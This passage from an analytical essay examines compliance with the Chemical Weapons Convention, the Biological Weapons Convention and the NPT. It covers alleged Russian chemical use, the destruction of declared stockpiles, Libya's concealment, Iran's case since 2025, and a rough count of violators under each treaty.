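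Russia denies the attacks, although it could have argued that dropping a little tear gas is not a "method of warfare", a phrase that the convention does not define. Franck would expect a government to exploit an unclear rule. Since Russia denies the acts instead, it apparently accepts that the rule is clear and that open defiance would have consequences for it, yet it has not stopped its soldiers despite thousands of reported attacks.

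Alternatively, local commanders may have decided to use gas because they found it useful, and their superiors may have let them continue. In that case, the Russian leadership would have been indifferent to the ban rather than determined to break it. But after several years of public accusations, it cannot claim ignorance, and a government that believed in the ban would have enforced it.

### New entries on the list and a lost seat

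In November 2019 the parties to the CWC changed its schedules for the first time and added the Novichok agents to Schedule 1. They adopted two proposals by consensus, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and one from Russia. Russia supported the change but denied that it had ever had a Novichok programme. The agents were already illegal as weapons, but listing them meant governments had to declare them and accept inspections of any site that made them.

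The amendment took effect in June 2020, and Navalny fell ill in August. The OPCW found that his poison closely resembled some of the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list. A government that declares none of its chemical weapons can ignore the additions, so the amendment was mainly useful for stating clearly what all the parties condemned.

Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council in 2023, after many years as a member, and failed to regain it in 2024, in 2025 and again on 24 November 2026. In the 2026 vote, Poland received 117 votes, Estonia 111 and Russia 46, according to figures from Ukraine's Foreign Ministry in Pressorg24's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО*. Russia still votes in the annual conference of all the parties and keeps its other rights.

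*Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом* (Telyashev, 2026) reports that Tarabrin said after the vote that more than a third of the Council now belonged to a single political and military bloc. His complaint about procedural fairness has some substance, since the Council needs a two-thirds majority for important decisions and a united third can block them. But Russia lost an election held under the same rules for everyone. The Salisbury attack came five years before Russia lost its seat, so resentment over the loss cannot explain the attack.

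### Sanctions

Individual governments and the European Union have imposed other penalties outside the OPCW. After Salisbury, more than 20 countries expelled well over 100 Russian diplomats, and the United States restricted trade and lending. After Navalny's first poisoning, the EU and Britain sanctioned six officials and a chemical research institute.

The United States and Britain imposed further sanctions in 2024 over the war in Ukraine, and the EU has sanctioned Russia's Radiological, Chemical and Biological Defence Troops and two of their research centres. A bombing in Moscow killed the troops' commander, General Igor Kirillov, in December 2024, and Ukrainian security officials claimed responsibility. Ukraine's count of chemical attacks kept rising over the next year and a half.

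Sanctions for chemical attacks had little chance of changing Russian behaviour during the war, because Russia was already under far heavier sanctions for the invasion. FDD's *Russia's Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026) argued that the European epibatidine finding might oblige the United States, under a 1991 law, to make its own determination within 60 days of whether Russia had used chemical weapons, and to impose more sanctions. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the finding "troubling" and said he had no reason to dispute it.

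### No finding against Russia

The OPCW has confirmed the chemical in several of these cases, but it has not named Russia as the perpetrator in any of them:

| Case | Chemical | Confirmed by OPCW laboratories | Who blames Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salisbury, 2018 | Novichok | yes | Britain and its allies; a British inquiry |
| Navalny, 2020 | Novichok | yes | Germany, France and others |
| Navalny, 2024 | epibatidine | no public finding | five European governments |
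| Ukraine | CS | yes, in samples from three visits | Ukraine and its allies |
| Ukraine | chloropicrin | no | the United States, the Netherlands, Germany |

Attribution matters because the OPCW's Executive Council must ask a violator to correct the violation before the parties can suspend its rights. The Council asked this of Syria only after the OPCW's own team had found Syria responsible. Russia has faced no such finding or demand. Rampling's October 2025 *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* called attribution essential to the Council's work and urged OPCW staff to help Ukraine identify those responsible.

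The 2018 decision that created an attribution team for Syria gave other countries a weaker form of help. A government investigating an attack on its own territory can ask the OPCW for expert assistance. Ukraine did so, and in November 2026 the OPCW circulated Ukraine's report to all the parties. Meduza, citing the Associated Press, calls the investigation the first to link the use of CS to the Russian military.

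The report concerns a single grenade, which Ukrainian investigators concluded a Russian drone dropped on a border guards' observation post near Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region, on 20 September 2024. They relied on the Russian-made grenade, laboratory results and digital evidence, including a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. The OPCW's staff judged that the Ukrainians' handling of evidence met OPCW standards. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026) stresses that the staff assessed the investigators' procedures and that this was not an OPCW verdict on Russia.

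According to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, Tarabrin replied that the 79-page report depended on a fabricated post from a defunct channel. A video from such a channel would be weak evidence by itself, but the laboratory results and the grenade do not depend on it. The more serious limitation is that Ukraine, which conducted the investigation, is a party to the war. Governments that already blamed Russia will accept the report, while those that prefer not to take sides can say they are still waiting for an independent finding.

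On 19 November Ukrainian prosecutors also named a suspect, Colonel Petr Popov, who commands a Russian air assault regiment. They allege that he ordered attacks in which his troops dropped at least seven gas grenades on border guards between September 2024 and January 2025. He is unlikely to appear before a Ukrainian court.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

The challenge inspection is the CWC's strongest tool, but no government has used it in almost 30 years. Russia could not count on the Executive Council to stop an inspection, because that takes a three-quarters majority, which the bloc that Tarabrin complains about could deny by itself. Russia's accusers also have sites to inspect, since they have already sanctioned several Russian institutes by name.

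The main practical problem is that an inspection would probably find little. Blum told Meduza that the epibatidine most likely came from an ordinary chemical laboratory, where staff could remove the traces before inspectors arrived. The treaty allows Russia to keep CS tear gas for its police, so finding a stockpile would not prove that Russia had used it in Ukraine. The OPCW does not routinely inspect such stocks, and its Director-General has said that it therefore cannot verify that governments use them only as the treaty allows.

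Governments also have political reasons for not requesting an inspection, although they seldom state them. An inspection that found nothing would let Russia claim that the OPCW had cleared it. Choosing the right building to inspect might require governments to reveal intelligence sources. Russia could respond by demanding inspections of Western defence laboratories, as the treaty's equal terms entitle it to do. It could also use the managed-access rules to bargain over entry for days, or refuse entry and rely on its Security Council veto to escape the worst consequences.

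FDD nevertheless argues that the United States and its partners should press for inspections in Russia and suspend its voting rights if it refuses them. The argument has some force, since a refusal would be a clear breach with no laboratory result to dispute. Whether Russia refused an inspection is also a simpler question for hesitant governments to vote on than who dropped a particular grenade. But a failed first attempt could weaken inspections as a tool for later cases where they might work better.

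Russia's accusers have instead used the treaty's milder steps. Britain and its partners have formally questioned Russia about Navalny's death through the Executive Council, and in March 2026 Rampling was still calling for a full answer. In 2025 three African governments, Benin, Chad and Mauritania, used the same part of the treaty to question Sudan about alleged chemical attacks in its civil war, so Western states questioning Russia are not the only ones to use the procedure.

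### The November 2026 conference

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention met in The Hague from 23 to 27 November 2026. Ukraine asked the OPCW to move from documenting chemical attacks to identifying those responsible, as Ukrinform's *Україна закликала ОЗХЗ встановити відповідальних за застосування Росією хімічних речовин на фронті* reports. On 25 November, a group of governments and the European Union called on Russia to stop using toxic chemicals and riot control agents in the war. *Meanwhile in Ukraine* reports 34 countries in the group, while Vivdych reports 35.

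That is fewer than a fifth of the convention's 193 parties. Many of the others had just voted to keep Russia off the Council in a secret ballot, which carried no risk for them, but far fewer were willing to accuse it by name. Some may doubt the evidence, and others buy Russian oil, grain or arms or regard the war as Europe's affair. The governments defending the rule were mostly those that already opposed Russia over the invasion.

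On the day of the joint statement, Russia's deputy representative said Moscow was working actively with the OPCW on a visit by the organisation's experts to investigate Ukraine, according to Sputnik's *莫斯科正在与禁化武组织积极开展合作以调查乌方使用有毒物质的情况* (2026). Russia was asking for help from an organisation whose findings it rejects whenever it is the suspect.

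## States that destroyed their chemical stockpiles

Eight governments joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, declared a stockpile and had to destroy it. They are the most informative cases because studying only violators, such as Syria and Russia, leaves out the governments that obeyed. On 7 July 2023 workers in Kentucky destroyed the last munition in the American stockpile, which was also the last of all the stocks declared by that date. The OPCW (2023) reported that its inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes since 1997.

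Six of the eight declared the following amounts, according to Koplow (2013), in *Train Wreck*, and Asada (2014), in *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*:

| State | Declared stockpile | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 40,000 tonnes | 2017 |
| United States | about 28,000 tonnes | 2023 |
| India | about 2,000 tonnes (estimate) | 2009 |
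| South Korea | about 2,000 tonnes (estimate) | 2008 |
| Libya | about 1,400 tonnes, mostly ingredients | 2017 |
| Albania | 16 tonnes | 2007 |

The other two states were Syria, which declared about 1,300 tonnes, and Iraq. Iraq joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2009 and declared the remains of its old arsenal, which lay in two bunkers that coalition aircraft had bombed in 1991. The bunkers were too dangerous for anyone to count their contents.

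The Chemical Weapons Convention gave its original parties ten years, until April 2007, to destroy their stockpiles, with interim targets of 1, 20 and 45 per cent. The parties could grant an extension, but not beyond 29 April 2012. Each government had to pay for the destruction and for the inspectors who monitored it. It could not dump the weapons at sea, bury them or burn them in open pits. It also had to give the highest priority to public safety and the environment, and these safety rules later made the deadline harder to meet.

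### Why the United States missed two deadlines

Congress ordered the destruction of the American stockpile in 1985, before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. The Army expected to finish within nine years for $1.7 billion. In 1994 a Pentagon official told the Senate that the government was confident it would meet the convention's ten-year limit. The work took until 2023 and cost close to $42 billion, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *U.S. is destroying the last of its once-vast chemical weapons arsenal* (2023). An arms control advocate quoted in Axios' *U.S. destroys last of massive chemical weapons stockpile* (2023) put the cost at around $40 billion.

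The design and condition of the weapons caused some of the delay. Most combined poison with explosives, and many were decades old, corroded or leaking. Political decisions caused much of the remaining delay. The Army had considered building only three incinerators on the American mainland and moving the weapons to them. Many voters did not want nerve gas travelling past their homes, and in 1994 Congress banned its transport between states. The Army then needed a destruction plant at each of its nine storage sites.

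People living near several depots also opposed incineration. Craig Williams, a cabinetmaker and Vietnam veteran who lived five miles from the Kentucky depot, was one of the leaders. The National Academy of Sciences had judged incineration safe, but Congress required other methods in Kentucky and at Pueblo, Colorado, before anyone had shown that these would work on the necessary scale. Poor management made matters worse. In 2003 congressional auditors described the programme as "in turmoil" after years of reorganisations and changes of leadership.

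The United States met the first two targets and needed an extension for the third. In 2006 it asked for the full five extra years, and Asada notes that it said in the request that it did not expect to finish by 2012 either. When the final deadline passed, the United States had destroyed just under 90 per cent of its stockpile. The remaining weapons were in Kentucky and Colorado, where the destruction plants were still under construction. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Senior Officials Host Media Roundtable*, officials put the cost of destroying this last tenth at more than $13.5 billion.

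The United States could probably have finished sooner. In 2010 the Pentagon told Congress that only moving the remaining weapons to the existing incinerators had a reasonable chance of completing the work by 2017. The 1994 law forbade this, and Congress left it in place. Under the general law of treaties, a government cannot use its own legislation to excuse a breach. American politicians put the wishes of a few communities ahead of an international deadline. But nobody in the dispute was trying to keep the weapons, and Williams and the Army disagreed only about how to destroy them.

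### How the other parties handled the breach

By 2011 it was clear that the United States, Russia and Libya would all miss the final deadline. That December the parties adopted the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), which confirmed that no further extension was possible. The parties told the three governments to finish "in the shortest time possible" and to set their own completion dates. The three also had to report to every regular session of the Executive Council, submit to an annual review and receive visiting delegations. The decision contained no penalty and did not use the word "violation". It attributed the delay to reasons unrelated to their commitment to disarm.

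Asada compares this to the procedures in environmental treaties that help a government return to compliance without accusing it of wrongdoing. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such procedure, and Asada, who took part in the last stage of the negotiations, recalls no discussion of including one. The parties improvised a procedure from their general power to make decisions, because the Executive Council did not think the treaty's sanctions were workable.

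The vote was 101 to 1, with Iran opposed. The Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline* reports that Iran's ambassador called the American delay "a clear-cut case of non-compliance" and accused Washington of creating another discriminatory system. Iran wanted the parties to declare a breach, report it to the United Nations and set a strict time limit. It also alleged that the United States secretly planned to keep some of its weapons. The American ambassador called this allegation "patently false".

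Iran had suffered large-scale chemical attacks in its war with Iraq in the 1980s, so it had more reason than most states to object. But its ambassador's speech did not mention Russia, which had more left to destroy. Sergey Batsanov, a former Soviet and Russian negotiator, thought Iran's vote had more to do with the dispute over its nuclear programme.

Iran was right about the law, whatever its motives. Koplow, an American law professor, concludes that the United States was in "material breach", a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. He argues that it should have admitted this publicly and accepted the consequences, because a powerful state that explains away a breach weakens the rule for everyone.

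The charge of discrimination is harder to support. Albania missed its 2007 deadline by about ten weeks without requesting an extension, and the OPCW took no formal action. In 2011, Libya received the same terms as the two great powers. The parties therefore seem to have been lenient about delays in general. However, no small state has tested whether they would tolerate an eleven-year delay, and it is doubtful that they would have been as patient with Iran.

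The United States set itself a completion date of September 2023 and finished more than two months early. Rozei (2023), in *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, attributes that date to a second five-year extension, but the 2011 decision had ruled that out. Rozei also reports that American officials feared rivals would cite the delays as evidence of hypocrisy. Concern for reputation may have helped keep the programme going, although Congress had its own reasons to continue, including leaking rockets near American towns.

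### Russia's declared stockpile

Russia declared the world's largest stockpile, held at seven sites, when its government could barely pay its bills. The negotiators had allowed for an extension of the destruction deadline largely with Russia's finances in mind. Russia began destroying its weapons only in December 2002 and reached the target of 1 per cent almost three years late. By the 2012 deadline it had destroyed 62 per cent of its stockpile. It planned to finish in 2015 but finished in September 2017, almost six years before the United States.

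Other countries paid for part of the destruction of Russia's chemical weapons, mainly because they feared someone might steal them. By Koplow's figures, the United States gave about $1 billion, and Germany, Canada and Britain together gave nearly $600 million. Russia counted only $970 million in foreign help, less than half of what it said donors had promised, and put its own spending at $5.7 billion.

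Inspectors watched Russia destroy some 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The Salisbury poisoning, six months after the destruction ended, involved an agent that Russia had never declared. A government can evidently give up a huge arsenal built for a war in Europe and still have a small capability that it finds useful. The amount a state destroys is therefore poor evidence of whether its leaders believe in the ban.

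### What Libya left out

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, soon after Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his programmes for weapons of mass destruction and repair relations with the West. It declared 23 tonnes of mustard agent, about 1,300 tonnes of ingredients for chemical weapons and 3,563 empty aerial bombs. Libya began destroying the mustard agent in October 2010 but stopped in February 2011 when a heating unit failed. The civil war and a UN embargo then kept the replacement part out of the country.

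After rebels overthrew Gaddafi later that year, the new government reported two sites that he had never disclosed. They held several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent and hundreds of kilograms more in plastic containers. The hidden stock was small, but it was closer to use because some of the agent was already loaded into munitions, while the declared stock consisted of bulk agent and empty bombs.

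OPCW inspectors had worked in Libya for seven years without finding its undeclared chemical weapons. The weapons were revealed because the government changed, as later happened in Syria. The Executive Council responded by urging other parties to help Libya destroy them. This was sensible, since the new leaders had volunteered the information and punishing them would have discouraged others from doing the same.

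Libya breached the Chemical Weapons Convention both by missing a deadline and by making a false declaration. It missed the deadline because of a broken machine, a war and an embargo, but it made the false declaration because its leader wanted to keep some weapons.

### Whether the weapons were worth keeping

Sceptics about arms control hold that governments gave up chemical weapons because they no longer wanted them, and that the treaty merely recorded the decision. This view can explain most of this record without reference to legitimacy or fairness.

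Military history largely supports the view that chemical weapons have limited military value. Gas injured about 1.3 million people in the First World War and killed nearly 100,000, but it did not decide the outcome. In the Second World War, the main European armies had far deadlier agents but did not use them in battle, apparently because each side feared retaliation. Iraq and Iran both used gas in the 1980s, and Koplow observes that the attacks did not necessarily bring decisive victories. Soldiers with masks and protective suits can survive a chemical attack, though the equipment slows them down. Wind may carry the gas back toward the attacker, and some agents contaminate the ground the attacker hopes to occupy.

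Gas works best against people who have no protection, such as the Syrian families who sheltered in basements. It is much less useful to an army that has accurate conventional weapons and expects to fight a well-equipped enemy. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a chemical attack. The Army began destroying some of its chemical weapons in the 1970s, and by the early 1980s the Pentagon had judged about 90 per cent of the stockpile obsolete.

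The $42 billion that the United States spent gives less support than it seems to for the usual argument that governments must have taken the obligation seriously because disarmament was expensive and intrusive. Congress had ordered the destruction of the old weapons before there was a treaty, and leaking munitions would have cost a great deal to store or destroy in any case. Much of the money went to safety standards and local consultation that American voters demanded. Russia's spending is somewhat better evidence, because Russia was poorer and might have left the weapons in their bunkers for decades.

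The United States gave up more than unwanted stock when it destroyed its chemical weapons, though the sacrifice was modest for a nuclear superpower. It had manufactured a new generation of them between 1987 and 1990, and in 1990 it agreed with the Soviet Union that each would destroy most of its stockpile but keep some. The Chemical Weapons Convention allowed no such reserve, and the United States destroyed the new munitions along with the old. It also gave up the right to retaliate with gas, which had been the stated purpose of its arsenal for generations.

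South Korea is the hardest case for the sceptics to explain. It destroyed its chemical weapons by 2008 even though North Korea, its main enemy, has never joined the convention and, according to the American government, still has a chemical weapons programme. South Korea could easily have argued, as Syria did, that it needed a deterrent. However, it was not giving up its only protection, because it had an alliance with the United States.

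India also destroyed its stockpile while it had hostile neighbours. Its two main rivals, China and Pakistan, had accepted the same ban, which may have made it easier for India to disarm. That would be a self-interested reason, and it wouldn't prove that India's leaders thought the rule morally binding.

India and South Korea are the two countries most likely to show whether governments will obey the ban at some risk to their security, but neither has explained why it destroyed its stockpile. India has released little about its former arsenal, and South Korea insisted that OPCW documents refer to it only as "a State Party". Outsiders therefore have almost no evidence of their motives.

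### Late in the open and cheating in secret

The American delay was much less dangerous to the treaty than Libya's concealment, although it lasted eleven years and involved thousands of tonnes of chemical agent, far more than Libya hid. Other governments knew where the American weapons were and how many remained, and could compare each year's progress with the plan. If the United States had decided to keep its weapons, inspectors would have seen the work stop. When a government hides weapons, its neighbours find out only through a defector, an attack or a change of regime, and by then they may have given up their own means of defence.

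Openness also gives other governments some evidence of intent. A state that wants to keep a weapon has little reason to declare it, let inspectors count it and build a plant to destroy it. Such a state could still use technical problems as an excuse to stall, as Iran suspected the United States of doing. The other parties could not rule this out in 2011, so it made sense for them to demand a completion date and regular reports. The suspicion was largely put to rest only when the United States finished destroying its stockpile.

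Between 2003 and 2009, American and British forces in Iraq recovered 4,530 old Iraqi munitions, some containing sarin or mustard agent. The forces destroyed the munitions without following the convention's transparency rules and told the OPCW only later. The United States argued that the convention did not apply to weapons recovered during a conflict in a country that had not yet joined. Iran replied that a party must declare any chemical weapons under its control, wherever they are.

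The troops had good reason to act quickly, because insurgents might have seized the munitions. But inspectors could not confirm afterwards what the munitions had contained or whether the troops had destroyed them all. Other governments had to rely on statements from the United States and Britain, which they did not have to do for the stockpiles in Kentucky and Colorado.

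## The unequal nuclear treaty as a comparison

All the violations described so far broke treaties that bind every party equally, so they cannot show how equal terms affect compliance. The NPT allows a comparison because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other parties. If fair terms make governments more likely to comply, they should break the NPT more often than the biological and chemical conventions. On a rough count they do, but the difference is small and unfairness does not explain it well. Iraq broke both equal and unequal rules within a decade and seems to have made little distinction between them.

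### The complaint against the NPT

Defenders of the NPT answer the charge of arbitrariness by describing its two classes of member as temporary. The non-nuclear states renounced nuclear weapons. In return, the five nuclear states promised in Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and Article IV gave all parties a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, accepts, much as Franck would, that such a bargain can justify unequal rules. But she objects that the non-nuclear states no longer see the five keeping their side of it. These states believe that a treaty meant to lead to disarmament is now used to manage the existing order for the benefit of the nuclear powers.

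Tannenwald describes four grievances. Some states have nuclear weapons or, like NATO members, rely on an ally's, while the rest can only trust in law and morality to protect them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks that non-nuclear states are not building weapons, but no comparable body checks whether the five recognized nuclear states are disarming. IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, are compulsory for the non-nuclear states and voluntary for the five. Finally, the United States and others have pressed some countries not to enrich uranium at all, although the treaty allows enrichment for peaceful purposes. Unequal inspection and enforcement are problems of procedural fairness, while unequal security and access to technology are problems of distributive fairness.

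The treatment of India made the resentment worse. India never joined the NPT, which it calls discriminatory, and it tested nuclear weapons openly in 1998. In 2005 the United States agreed to sell it civil nuclear technology anyway, and in 2008 the main exporting countries made an exception to their rules to allow such sales, even though India kept its weapons. Many parties concluded that a state could do better by refusing the treaty than by obeying it. Pakistan, which did not get the same exception, cited India's as a reason to block talks on a treaty to end the production of bomb material.

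Sceptics reply that governments decide about nuclear weapons on security grounds and that complaints of unfairness are, in the words of one sceptic Tannenwald quotes, "a cynical rationalization". She answers that states with no interest in a bomb regularly make the same complaint. This is good evidence that those states are sincere, but it also counts against the idea that unfairness causes violations, because they resent the treaty and still obey it.

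Tannenwald has better evidence for a different effect, which is that governments that support the NPT refuse new burdens under it, such as stricter inspections or tougher rules on withdrawal, because they consider them unfair. She adds that the nuclear powers cannot persuade these governments to care more about Iran and North Korea, although she concedes that security and economic interests may explain part of their reluctance.

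Harald Müller, then head of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, took a similar view in a 2013 essay for the Hiroshima Report, a review of how states carry out their nuclear commitments. Western governments once settled their own dispute over nuclear trade with common export rules and a stronger inspection agreement. The same dispute between Western and developing countries, which were much further apart, blocked almost every later attempt to tighten the system. Müller thinks inequality destroys solidarity among the parties during a crisis over a violation, when they need it most. His claim, like the better-supported part of Tannenwald's, is about how other governments respond to a violator and does not explain why a government would build a bomb.

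### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to adopt a final document by consensus. The eleventh conference closed in New York on 22 May 2026 without one, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. *A Broken Bargain*, an essay from the London think tank BASIC, reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet, put forward four drafts. The talks failed largely because delegates could not agree on how to describe Iran's obligations and its breach of its inspection agreement. The United States blamed governments that did not take the Iranian threat seriously enough. The head of the Russian delegation, Andrei Belousov, told the newspaper Kommersant that American and Israeli actions were at fault.

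BASIC considers the failing bargain between the two classes of member a deeper cause. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. All the nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals, and several are enlarging them. Meanwhile they press Iran, North Korea and possible future nuclear states such as Saudi Arabia to show restraint.

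*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) gives a narrower explanation, that each of the last three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue. This fits the immediate events better. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference failed over the war in Ukraine. Nuclear powers also did much of the blocking. The United States and Britain, joined by Canada, rejected the 2015 text, and Russia alone rejected the 2022 text. Resentment among the non-nuclear states may have made compromise harder, but they did not reject either text as a group.

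Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds that the parties have remained divided since the meeting over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Their legal obligations stay the same whether or not a conference agrees on a text, so three failures in a row are better evidence of the treaty's standing than of compliance with it.

### The states that broke it

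The IAEA's board of governors has formally found five states in breach over serious secret nuclear work:

| State | What it did | How others found out |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | ran a secret bomb programme in the 1980s | inspections after the 1991 Gulf War |
| North Korea | hid plutonium, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 | IAEA analysis of samples in 1992 |
| Libya | bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design on the black market | Western intelligence, then Gaddafi's own disclosure in 2003 |
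| Syria | apparently built a secret reactor | Israel's bombing of the site in 2007 |
| Iran | hid enrichment work and, according to the IAEA, had an organised weapons programme until 2003 | an exiled opposition group in 2002, then inspections |

Some less serious cases involved small experiments. Romania's new government revealed in 1992 that the Ceaușescu dictatorship had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium. South Korea disclosed in 2004 that its scientists had enriched a little uranium and separated some plutonium without reporting it. Soon afterwards, inspectors found that Egypt had also failed to report nuclear experiments. The board expressed concern about South Korea but did not formally find it in non-compliance. Critics could call this favouritism towards an American ally, though South Korea had reported the work itself and cooperated quickly.

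The treaty's inequality is a poor explanation for the five serious cases. More than 180 non-nuclear states live under the same unequal rules, and nearly all of them obey. The violators must differ in some other way, and the obvious candidates are dangerous enemies, secretive governments and a desire for prestige. North Korea did complain about procedure in 1993, when it accused the IAEA of bias for demanding access to two suspicious sites, but it had already given the agency a false declaration.

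### Iran since the 2025 finding

Iran's case is still developing. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026. The June 2026 resolution seems to have been separate, since Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) describes it as demanding access and an account of Iran's enriched uranium.

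Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the 2025 finding, and the United States soon joined. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, under whom Iran officially forbade nuclear weapons.

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, as Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. They soon disagreed about inspections. Scripps News' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, while Iran said visits would have to wait for a final deal. On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China opposed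 the move and can veto any action by the Council.

Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* describes a confidential IAEA report from November, according to which Iran refuses to discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks. The agency cannot verify what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about in June 2025. Since then, its inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station.

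Iran remains a party to the NPT and says it is committed to the treaty. In Dominican Republic Post's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group describes Tehran as keeping one foot in the treaty and the other near the exit. Pressure to leave has grown. Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026) reports calls to reconsider membership, including from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes a similar argument in parliament. RIA Novosti reported that on 23 November the head of a parliamentary committee said several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the leadership.

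The attacks have strengthened Iran's complaint about fairness. Two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, bombed its facilities while Iran was still a party. Former Iranian negotiator Seyed Hossein Mousavian says Tehran also fears that inspectors' information could reach the United States and Israel and help them choose targets. This may explain why Iran has refused access since June 2025, but it cannot explain the uranium traces or the weapons work, which both came before the attacks. If Iran now builds a bomb, fear of another attack will be at least as good an explanation as resentment of the treaty's two classes of members.

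The September vote is also a small test of Müller's argument about solidarity. The board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran, with eight abstentions, and most of the 23 had no nuclear weapons. The three opponents were Niger and two of the nuclear-armed states that the treaty favours, Russia and China. Some of the abstentions may reflect the resentment Müller describes. However, most parties to the CWC also held back from accusing Russia in November, so governments are reluctant to confront a violator under an equal treaty too.

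### A rough count

One way to compare the three treaties is to divide the number of known violators by the number of states that have joined. The count includes a state once per treaty if strong public evidence shows that it secretly sought, kept or used the banned weapon while legally bound. Strong evidence includes a finding by an international body or an admission by the state's own authorities or their successors. Russia counts as a violator of the CWC because several independent kinds of evidence indicate a breach, although no international body has named it. Missed destruction deadlines do not count, and neither do accusations that rest mainly on one government's word.

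| Treaty | States | Clear violators | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 191 | 5: Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria, Iran | 2.6% |
| BWC | 190 | 2: Soviet Union, South Africa | 1.1% |
| CWC | 193 | 3: Syria, Libya, Russia | 1.6% |

The NPT total includes North Korea, because it began breaching the treaty before it announced its withdrawal. South Africa joined the BWC in 1975 and in the 1980s ran a secret programme called Project Coast, which developed germs and poisons to kill the apartheid government's opponents. The country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission held public hearings on the programme in 1998.

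A looser rule would also count minor and disputed cases. Romania, South Korea and Egypt would bring the NPT to eight violators, or 4.2 per cent. Iraq, which hid the remains of its programme after ratifying, and North Korea, which the United States accuses of having biological weapons, would bring the BWC to four, or 2.1 per cent. Iran, Myanmar and Sudan, which the United States accuses of violations, would bring the CWC to six, or 3.1 per cent. The NPT has the highest rate under both rules, as expected from the fairness argument.

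Many non-nuclear states would also count the five nuclear powers as violators for failing to disarm. Including them would double the NPT's clear cases to ten, or 5.2 per cent. This count excludes them because Article VI requires negotiation in good faith but sets no date for disarmament, and because no court or inspectorate has found any of them in breach. A defender of the five would be more likely to make that choice than a diplomat from Egypt or Brazil.

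### Why the count proves little

The table's ten entries are too few to support a firm conclusion. If violations were spread at random across the three treaties in proportion to their membership, five or more of the ten would fall on the NPT about one time in five. The entries are also not independent, since Libya and Syria each appear twice.

The ranking also depends on how one measures the rate. The NPT has been in force since 1970, the BWC since 1975 and the CWC since 1997. Per decade in force, the NPT has had about 0.9 clear violators, the BWC 0.4 and the CWC 1.0. By that measure, the equal chemical treaty has done slightly worse than the unequal nuclear one.

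The BWC's recorded violation rate may be low only because the treaty has no inspectors. Under the NPT, IAEA inspectors regularly visit non-nuclear states and can detect traces of small experiments. A defector exposed the Soviet biological programme, and South Africa's became known after a change of government. Other biological programmes may have escaped notice, so the BWC's true violation rate could be higher than the NPT's.

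Nuclear weapons are also more valuable to governments than biological or chemical weapons. A small nuclear arsenal can deter a much stronger enemy, but few governments expect germs or gas to do the same. One would therefore expect more governments to cheat on a nuclear ban even if its terms were equal. The comparison's most serious flaw is probably that it cannot separate the effect of unequal rules from the effect of a more tempting weapon.

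Governments also joined the treaties for different reasons. Some signed the NPT to get nuclear technology or to reassure a neighbour, and North Korea joined in 1985 after the Soviet Union pressed it to and promised it reactors. Syria joined the CWC to avoid air strikes. A government that joins for such reasons may cheat whether or not the terms are equal. Some of the governments that objected most strongly never joined, so they cannot be counted as violators. India objected to the NPT's inequality, stayed out, and built its weapons legally. Unfair terms may therefore do more to keep states out of a treaty than to make members break it.

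The names of the states involved are more informative than the percentages. Libya and Syria broke both the unequal nuclear treaty and the equal chemical one. The United States accuses North Korea of breaking the BWC and Iran of breaking the CWC, and Iraq used gas in breach of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, an older equal rule. The same few governments appear under different treaties, which suggests that compliance depends more on the government and its situation than on whether the rules are equal.

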